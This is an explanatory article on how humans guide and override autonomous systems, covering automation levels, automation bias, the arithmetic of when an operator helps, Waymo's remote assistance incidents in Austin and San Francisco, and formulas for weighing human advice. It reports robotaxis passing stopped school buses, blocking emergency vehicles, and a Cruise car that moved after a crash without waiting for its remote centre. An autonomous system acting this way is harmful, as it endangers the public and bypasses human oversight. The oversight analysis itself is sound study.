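# Human Guidance and Override of Autonomous Systems

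## How people and machines share decisions

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include robotaxis, autopilots, missile defences and programs that write software. Most have an operator, the person who guides, supervises or can overrule the system while it works. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) observe in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that automation changes a person's job, often into that of a supervisor, but does not remove the need for a person. Decades of research have found that supervising a machine can itself be complicated.

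When an operator and a machine disagree, one common answer is that the human should always prevail. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, places ultimate control of every combat system with people. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual reason, which is that people are accountable for how the system performs, so they must be able to stop it, redirect it or take over by hand. But people are sometimes wrong when the machine is right, and sometimes they are too slow. Barnes and colleagues would let a machine avoid a collision without waiting for permission, and they call the resulting tension "the conundrum of control". If the human always prevails, nothing prevents harmful overrides, which replace a correct machine choice with a worse one.

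The other common way to settle a disagreement is to side with whichever party is more accurate. This is better, but average accuracy doesn't show who is right in a particular case. A machine that is right nine times in ten is still sometimes wrong, and an operator with a poorer record may know something that shows this is one of those times. Barnes and colleagues expect the human to know more about political implications and changing objectives, and the machine to have more precise methods for particular technical problems. The accuracy rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, and it requires a measured record for both parties on the kind of decision at hand, which often nobody has.

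### Forms of human input

Operators can guide a machine without taking over. The weakest input is information, as when an operator tells the machine that a bridge is closed and leaves it to choose the route. A suggestion proposes an action, which the machine may reject. Limits set in advance bind the machine but leave it free to act within them. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) illustrates this with a subordinate who must get the boss to Los Angeles on Monday. The boss can give only that goal, or can also name the booking site, ask for a non-stop flight and require a phone call before any decision that costs more than $100.

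That phone call is an example of approval, which is human permission that the machine (or here the subordinate) needs before it acts. An override is the strongest intervention because it replaces the machine's choice with a human's, while refusing approval only blocks a plan. As a standing arrangement, however, approval restricts the machine more, because a machine that needs permission can do nothing by itself, while one that is only subject to override can do anything the operator fails to stop.

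Deference means letting the other party's judgment stand. An operator defers by accepting a plan they would not have chosen, and a machine defers by following a suggestion that conflicts with its own estimate.

With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves, while with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are busy or unsure, since the machine then goes ahead only if the human is on the loop. Barnes and colleagues describe an on-the-loop missile defence that the operator can override up to a critical time limit, after which it responds to the incoming missile automatically.

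Many writers use "human in the loop" more loosely than this. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase to several traditions that gave the person different roles. The person was there to prevent harm in aviation, to authorise grave actions in the debate over autonomous weapons, and mostly to supply corrections for further training in machine learning. They also warn that approval is weaker in practice than in theory, because users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

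### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of these arrangements has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The table lists the levels in the wording later writers mostly use, with a program that books Miller's Monday flight as the example.

| Level | What the computer does | The flight to Los Angeles |
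|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The traveller searches and books alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | The program lists every Monday flight |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the nine o'clock non-stop |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It buys the ticket once the traveller agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It buys in ten minutes unless the traveller cancels |
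| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It buys and sends a receipt |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It buys and shows the receipt on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | It buys and sends a receipt only when its own rules call for one |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It buys and takes no instructions |

The human is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the traveller can at best undo what the program has already done. Mutlu, in a University of Wisconsin lecture, gives examples from ordinary software, placing Gmail's suggested replies at level 5, autocorrect at level 6 and the spam filter at level 7. Autocorrect doesn't quite fit level 6, because the typist can only reverse a change after the program has made it, but it does show how short the time for a veto can be.

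Miller points out that the ten-level scale describes how much authority the computer has, but not which tasks it has authority over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. The booking program might collect and rank fares with no human involvement, then recommend one flight (level 4) and pay only after the traveller agrees (level 5).

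A person who can override a system only at the last step can do little about errors in the earlier ones. A traveller who approves the purchase has the final say over the ticket, but if the program never searched one of the airlines, the traveller has no way of knowing that a better flight existed. Barnes and colleagues consider filtering information a good candidate for automation and want human oversight mainly where an action has important consequences. That seems sensible, but the person overseeing the action then depends on whatever information the filter let through.

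### What supervision does to the supervisor

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine fails to flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Experimenters have measured this bias in doctors, among others. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance the misuse of automation and contrast it with disuse, in which people neglect automation that would have helped them. Both are failures to judge when to trust the machine, and correcting one can easily cause the other.

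An overseer is there mainly to catch a model's bad answers, but some assistance mostly helps people recognise good ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI model's two candidate answers to each question. On 122 questions where confidence was low, this raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

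An operator also needs situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This takes time to build. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators who ran industrial plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time and has to make decisions with minimal information.

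Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, built this into a wider argument that has shaped the field ever since. Designers automate whatever they can, partly because they regard operators as unreliable, and leave operators an arbitrary set of tasks they couldn't automate. The main ones are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But the better the automation, the less prepared operators are to take over. This irony of automation has several separate causes.

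Skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process's output smoothly to a new value with a few small adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent months watching a screen may have become a novice again. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running does.

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

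If a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for checking them, and no amount of training changes this. When the operator and the computer disagree, Bainbridge asks, "which of the decisions is to be accepted?"

She proposed practical remedies. Operators could take manual control for a short period in every shift or practise on simulators, and alarms could monitor the system. Where failures unfold within seconds, the response should be automatic. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Her paper is a short argument based on process plants and cockpits, and it does not measure the size of each effect. Mitchell and colleagues think the argument also applies to AI agents, whose users hand over the work they would need to practise to stay able to judge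 it. They describe the evidence as still emerging.

### Counting what an operator adds

Each time a machine makes a choice and a person reviews it, one of four things happens.

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Correct action | Harmful override |
| Machine is wrong | Missed error | Caught error |

The bottom right cell holds only if the operator replaces the error with something correct. When there are only two options, rejecting the wrong one guarantees this, but a planner who rejects a bad route can easily pick another bad one.

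To find out whether the operator improves on the machine working alone, count the errors they catch and subtract the correct choices they spoil:

**Net gain = (machine error rate × share of errors caught) − (machine success rate × share of correct choices overturned)**

Suppose a machine errs 10% of the time, and its operator corrects 40% of the errors but also overturns 5% of the correct choices. On average, in 100 decisions the operator fixes 4 errors (40% of 10) and spoils 4.5 correct choices (5% of 90), which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. The operator does harm despite being eight times as likely to overrule a wrong choice as a right one, because there are nine times as many right ones.

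When the machine errs 20% of the time, however, the same operator improves the result, repairing 8 errors and spoiling 4 correct choices in every 100 decisions, a gain of 4 percentage points. The operator breaks even at a machine error rate of about 11%. Below that rate, this operator should leave the machine alone, provided all mistakes are equally serious.

The two kinds of error are often not equally serious. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives a clear example: a train that brakes for an object it has mistaken for a person may only lose time, but a train that fails to detect a real person may kill them. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a harmful override, the operator in the first example prevents 40 units of harm in every 100 decisions and adds 4.5. The operator is then well worth having, despite making the combined system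 slightly less accurate. They reduce total harm as long as a missed error is more than about 13% worse than a harmful override.

The two shares in the formula are not independent of each other. An operator who intervenes more readily will catch more errors and also spoil more correct choices. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) separates skill from readiness by means of signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. Write *H* for the share of errors that a checker corrects and *F* for the share of correct items that they wrongly change. Then

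*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The quantity *d′* measures how well the checker tells wrong from right, and *c* measures how much evidence they want before they step in.

The operator above has a *d′* of about 1.4. In the standard version of the model, an operator with this skill would do better with a different threshold for overruling the machine. If missed errors and mistaken overrides are equally harmful and the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the operator should step in rarely, catching about 19% of errors and overturning about 1% of correct choices. This would turn the half-point loss into a gain of nearly a point. If missed errors are ten times as harmful, the operator should overrule far more often, catching about 78% of errors and overturning about 27% of correct choices. An employer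 who praises staff only for the errors they catch will push them to overrule freely whatever the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that tests have the same problem when they score only caught errors, because they reward suspicion.

The accounting also shows why a person can improve the decisions of a more accurate machine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who forms a view, sees the machine's advice and then follows or rejects it. The share of the machine's errors they catch is their own accuracy multiplied by how often they reject wrong advice that conflicts with their view. The share of its correct choices they overturn is their own error rate multiplied by how often they reject right advice that conflicts with their view. If a person is right 70% of the time and the machine 90%, and the person rejects 60% of the wrong advice that conflicts with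 their view and 10% of the right advice that does, they catch 42% of the errors and overturn 3% of the correct choices. Together they are right 91.5% of the time. The model assumes that person and machine err independently. If the same evidence misleads both, the person will catch fewer errors.

Real operators are hard to place on this scale. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that research is mixed on whether human oversight helps, and that people override accurate outputs when they trust the system too little or themselves too much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that, besides good judgment, catching an error requires that the relevant cue be visible in time, that the overseer notice it, and that they have the means to act on it. Having those means is a large part of what lawyers and designers call meaningful human control, the standard that people must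 have enough understanding, time, power and responsibility to have real control over a machine. Checking also takes effort, which the formula leaves out. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

The shares also change as machines improve. If the error rate in the example falls from 10% to 2% and the operator carries on as before, the loss grows from half a point to about four points, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct choices to overturn. To break even, the operator would have to overturn fewer than one correct choice in a hundred. The operator will probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, since *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If the share caught halves to 20%,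 breaking even would mean overturning only about one correct choice in 250.

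## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for advice

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but when its software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a person in an office hundreds or thousands of miles away. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, calls this remote assistance and says that the car always makes the final decision. In two events a few weeks apart in the winter of 2025–26, cars in San Francisco waited too long for answers, and a car in Austin acted on a wrong one.

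### How a car asks for help

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies that run driverless vehicles and asked what their remote staff do. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which Aurora's staff give a driverless truck information or advice when it requests help, and the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, sent Markey a more detailed account.

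When a Waymo car's software detects an ambiguous scene, it sends a question with views from the car's cameras, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without help. The system passes the question to a free agent trained for that kind of request. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent enters an answer and returns to a pool to wait for the next car. McNamara says the average time between question and answer is "a matter of seconds".

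The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and McNamara says it resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. If an answer arrives in time, the software checks it against current conditions and can use it, delay it or reject it. In one example he gives, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and about 250 milliseconds if the centre is overseas.

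These numbers support Waymo's statement that its agents are not secretly driving. Its cars covered more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent was on duty. With 400,000 rides a week, agents had less than two minutes for each ride, even if they were never idle. Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret, so it is not known how much of that time the cars needed.

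An agent who only answers questions avoids one of Bainbridge's main worries about supervision, having to stay alert for hours in front of a machine that rarely fails. But the agent has little time to build situation awareness, because they first see the street when the question arrives and are expected to answer within seconds. Zoox, another robotaxi company, tries to help by showing its staff the car's planned actions as well as what its sensors detect, including sound.

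### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote driving, a person controls the vehicle's movements from a distance, while in remote assistance the person supplies information or advice and the software drives. Delay is more dangerous in remote driving because the person steers and brakes from a picture that is already out of date. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that neither research nor any federal standard has established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

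Tesla's remote staff normally advise the car, but as a last resort they may drive it themselves. They can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants them access, and they can't exceed 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, its staff had used this tool only in training.

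The companies' letters also describe what the vehicle does when help fails to arrive.

| Company | What remote staff can do | If nobody answers or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | The car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
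| Tesla | Advise, change the route, nudge the car, or drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | The car drives on until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | The car can pull over by itself |

The "advice" that remote staff give can be a suggestion or an approval. A path that the car may decline is a suggestion. But Motional's staff can also approve a plan that the car proposes, and staff at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. If the vehicle won't make such a move without approval, staff can block it by withholding approval, and the vehicle can still decline to move after they give it.

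### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

On a clear day, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, a road with two lanes in each direction and no central barrier. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, which are folding stop signs, were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

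Three other cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane beside the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The car was right to stop, but a person's answer led it to make a worse choice. Waymo would call the answer advice because the car could reject it, but it had the effect of a harmful override. Without an answer, the car might have waited until the bus retracted its stop arms, or it might have decided on its own to move off, as Waymo cars had done at other school buses.

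Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. Its report criticises Waymo at length for using staff in the Philippines, who hold local licences, but doesn't mention that this agent was in Michigan. Being there makes both explanations less likely. Signals to Waymo's US centres typically take 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms stayed out throughout the exchange, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them. Overseas staff may bring other risks, but this incident is not evidence of them. The NTSB has not yet explained what the agent saw or why they gave that answer.

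### Whether cars reject dangerous advice

The companies assured Markey that bad advice would not make their vehicles unsafe. Zoox wrote that its car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Nuro, which develops self-driving software, said its system overrides risky input. Waymo was more cautious, saying that its cars can reject advice and that it designed them to refuse unsafe paths.

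A car can refuse an unsafe path much more easily than it can check an answer about what a scene means. If an agent suggests a route and a cyclist is in the way, the car's sensors detect the cyclist whatever the agent believes, so the car can refuse based on its own data. The Austin car asked about the bus's signals because its software was uncertain about them, and that uncertainty also made it hard for the car to recognise a wrong answer. The car could still have given some weight to its original reason for stopping, and there are formal rules for weighing advice by its reliability. Waymo hasn't published the rule its cars use.

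The law makes drivers wait for a school bus because a child can step out from behind it too late for anyone to brake. The car's collision avoidance may well have been working as it passed the bus, as Waymo told regulators it was in earlier school bus incidents, and might have let the car brake for a child in the road. But the dangerous part of the advice was to move at all, and avoiding a crash that morning doesn't show that the car had rejected that part.

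Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, describes a similar case from before Austin in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported.

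These two cases show that cars don't always reject dangerous advice, but they can't show how often the safeguard fails, because the public may see video of a car following a wrong answer but sees nothing when a car ignores one. To judge the safeguard, an outsider would need to know how many answers were wrong and what share of those the cars rejected. Waymo says it tests the software in every release. It also hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance in 2025, but the audit, as Waymo describes it, covered training, working practices and whether the work was assistance rather than driving. None of the seven companies would tell Markey even how often staff intervene.

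### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm before going ahead. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited for replies on streets that were already jammed.

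According to a summary of a March 2026 city hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's replies on its hotline for emergency crews. Waymo apologised and eventually suspended the service during the outage.

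Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, more cars needed an answer at the same moment.

A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day 12 requests a minute come in, and nobody waits long. Then a power cut raises the rate to 30 a minute for 20 minutes before it returns to 12.

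| Minutes since the power cut began | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 5 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 120 | 6 minutes |
| 45 | 0 | None |

The backlog grows by 10 cars a minute during the power cut. Afterwards it shrinks by only 8 a minute, so the agents need another 25 minutes to clear it. If the unfamiliar scenes also raise the time per request from 30 seconds to 40, the agents can handle only 15 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 15 cars a minute instead of 10.

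In this example, the company could stop the backlog from growing either by putting 50% more agents on duty or by cutting the cars' requests by a third. After the blackout, Waymo mainly tried to cut requests. It began sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also told the hearing that it had set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first, but it would not say when it would expand its capacity to respond.

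Waymo plans its staffing from forecasts by city, time of day and expected mileage. That works when cars run into trouble independently, because they usually need help at different times. A power cut, an earthquake or a large police operation causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once, and averages from ordinary days are of little use in predicting how many staff they will need. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of cars available when necessary, which limits new requests but doesn't help cars that are already stuck.

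The order in which remote staff answer requests can matter as much as how many they answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a car at the back of such a line doesn't help until the car at the front can move. Before Waymo explained the jams, Smith suggested that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also wondered whether the staff had offered suggestions that the cars would not accept. Waymo's account confirms the backlog but doesn't establish whether either problem contributed to it.

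### Designing the question and the default

The question in Austin combined two facts, so "No" would be correct both if the vehicle was not a school bus and if it was a school bus with its signals off. An agent who failed to recognise the bus would have given the same answer as one who thought its lights were off, and the car had no way to distinguish the two. "No" was also the answer that let the car proceed. If the question had been "Has the bus switched off its lights and folded in its stop arms?", the car would have moved only on a "Yes", and an agent who was unsure could have answered "No" and caused only a short wait.

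Waymo measures whether its agents' answers are correct and how long they take, which may affect how carefully agents look at a scene. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses their certification and has to retrain before returning to live work. Agents therefore have reason to be both careful and quick, and the balance probably matters most when a scene needs a second look.

Designers can also treat advice that makes a car more cautious differently from advice that makes it less cautious. An agent who wrongly tells a car to wait usually causes a delay, but one who wrongly tells it to pass a school bus may cause a child's death. A car could therefore accept any instruction to stay put but refuse to leave a legally required stop on one person's instruction alone. This rule adds little delay at a school bus, because the driver soon folds in the stop arms, but at a traffic light without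 power it could leave a car stranded for hours until the power returns.

A second opinion is a compromise between these. If one agent in a hundred would wrongly release a car, and a second made mistakes independently at the same rate, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. The real improvement would be smaller because both would see the same pictures. But checking every request twice would raise the ordinary load in the invented example from 12 a minute to 24, more than the ten agents can handle. If only one request in ten needed a second check, the load would be about 13.

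The designer must also decide what the car does when nobody answers. Waiting is safe behind a school bus but dangerous in front of a fire engine, and pulling over isn't always safe either. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then tried to pull over with the person trapped underneath. Koopman points out that the car had sent an alert to its remote centre but began to move without waiting for a reply. Waiting a few seconds might have prevented the worst of the pedestrian's injuries. Waymo says its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed it.

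People can help after a crash in ways that software doesn't. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the car stopped almost immediately in its lane. The NTSB reports that an agent in Novi then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

### Advice or control

Waymo defends "advice, not control" on the grounds that its staff neither watch the cars continuously nor steer them, so a slow or broken connection can't cause a crash the way it could with a remote driver. It also points to its cars' first 127 million miles without a driver, in which they had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the whole system, including the remote staff and their mistakes, is safer than ordinary driving in that respect, but it doesn't show how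 much the staff contribute or how dangerous their mistakes are.

The two sides disagree about school buses. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that the company was confident its cars were safer around them than human drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman gave a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the cars broke the law around school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. The human standard is not high, as five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Both claims could be right, because Waymo's cars could commit more violations than human drivers and still be safer.

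Markey's office argues that frequent help from staff would undermine the companies' claims that their vehicles are autonomous. It adds that a car which pulls over when it loses contact with its staff must depend on them. But a car that can always stop somewhere safe needs staff only to finish the journey, not to avoid harm. The blackout provides a stronger objection, because many cars stood in junctions and traffic lanes instead of reaching a safe place.

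Smith thinks that the car's behaviour while it waits for advice should decide how engineers classify it. On the standard scale of driving automation, a Level 4 car handles everything within its operating limits, including a safe stop, without a person. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not is closer to Level 3, at which the car relies on a person to step in when asked. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, goes further and suggests that a car that asks for help drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds. Smith's classification seems to fit better, because Level 2 assumes a driver who watches the road continuously and can brake, and Waymo's agents do neither.

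In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman argues that he now considers the choice between "driver" and "assistant" a mistake. He asks instead whether a person's decision can hurt someone, whether or not that person has a steering wheel. Remote staff may have to judge whether a light is red, what a police officer's gesture means, whether a shape in the road is a person, or whether a car may cross into the oncoming lane. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman counts such decisions as part of the driving task. The Austin case supports his view, because a one-word answer decided whether the car obeyed the law.

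He worries most about accountability. If the computer is legally the driver, an agent can give an answer that causes a crash and bear no responsibility for it, which leaves companies free to hire the cheapest staff they can find. He would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible whenever the computer is driving, even if it was following bad advice. He warns against blaming only the staff, since a company could then use a low-paid employee to shield itself. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, would hold the assistant and the employer accountable only as far as each avoidably contributed to the harm. In Austin, that standard would cover whoever wrote the question and whoever allowed one answer to release the car.

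### Investigations and proposed rules

Waymo's trouble with school buses began before January 2026, and the company first attributed it to a software change rather than to human advice. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way and moved off while its signals were still active. Waymo knew of 12 resulting traffic citations. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December.

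*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, after finding that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The wrong answer of 12 January is one known cause. NHTSA has not said how many of the other incidents involved remote staff, so they cannot all be blamed on bad advice or all be treated as proof that the software fix failed.

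Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. He also criticises Waymo for refusing the Austin school district's request to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running.

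The NTSB has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the incidents. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles by November 2026. All of them were subject to recalls because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Neither recall has any known link to remote advice. If Waymo still had only 70 agents on duty, each would now serve about 64 cars instead of 43. The company says that its cars make far fewer requests per mile than they used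 to, which would offset some of the extra load on a normal day.

No federal standard governs remote assistance. Markey's report calls on policymakers to set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further, but doesn't propose any figures. Koopman advises the states that remote staff should hold a licence for the type of vehicle they assist, have documented training and regular tests, and work within the courts' jurisdiction, and that companies should record who gave each answer. These rules might improve the advice, but they would not have prevented the backlog in San Francisco. Smith's proposal is more relevant to that problem. He wants the engineering standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop, so that stopping in a live traffic lane to wait for help would not qualify.

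## Formal models of how much weight a machine should give human advice

Waymo's cars check human answers before using them, but the company hasn't said how much weight the cars give those answers. Researchers have published rules for weighing human advice in simpler machines. Most of these rules depend on estimates of how often the machine is right and how often the person is, and they can fail badly when either estimate is wrong.

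### Learning from a person's labels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A person watching it can speed this up by labelling its actions "right" or "wrong". *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats each label as evidence about which action is best. Most earlier methods turned each label into extra reward, so designers had to decide how much reward a "right" was worth.

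Their method needs one number about the person, the reliability *C*, which is the probability that a label is correct. Write *n* for the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. Judging by the labels alone, the probability that the action is the right one is

*C*ⁿ / (*C*ⁿ + (1 − *C*)ⁿ).

Suppose an agent must turn left or right, *C* is 0.8, and right has two net votes. Since 0.8² is 0.64 and 0.2² is 0.04, the labels alone give right a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and left about 0.06. The agent's own experience gives right 0.3 and left 0.7. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for right and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for left. When these are rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of right is about 0.87, so the advice has reversed the agent's preference.

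Each net vote multiplies the odds by *C*/(1 − *C*), which is 4 in this example. If *C* is 0.5, each vote multiplies the odds by 1, so no number of votes will change them. The next table shows the effect of the assumed reliability when the same agent receives the same two votes.

| Reliability the agent assumes | Two net votes multiply the odds by | Final probability of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
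| 0.6 | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 361 | 0.99 |

If the person's true reliability is 0.6, the agent should still slightly favour turning left. An agent that assumes 0.95 will almost always turn right, so overestimating *C* can lead it to follow bad advice. An agent with a correct estimate can make the same mistake. One label from a person who is right 99% of the time multiplies the odds by 99, enough to take an agent from 90% in favour of waiting to 92% in favour of going. When such a person is wrong, as the human agent who answered the car in Austin was, the machine will usually follow them.

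The formula also assumes that the person knows the right answer and makes errors only at random. Somebody who misunderstands the task will give the same wrong label repeatedly, and the formula treats each one as independent evidence. With *C* at 0.8, five such labels multiply the odds in favor of the wrong answer by 1,024.

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. The teacher was a program that stored the correct move for every position, so they could set how often it labelled an action and how often the label was right. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the result of learning without the teacher and 1 is the best possible result. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of three rival methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled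 half the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still scored highest in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it scored 0.13, below two rivals that scored 0.25 and 0.17.

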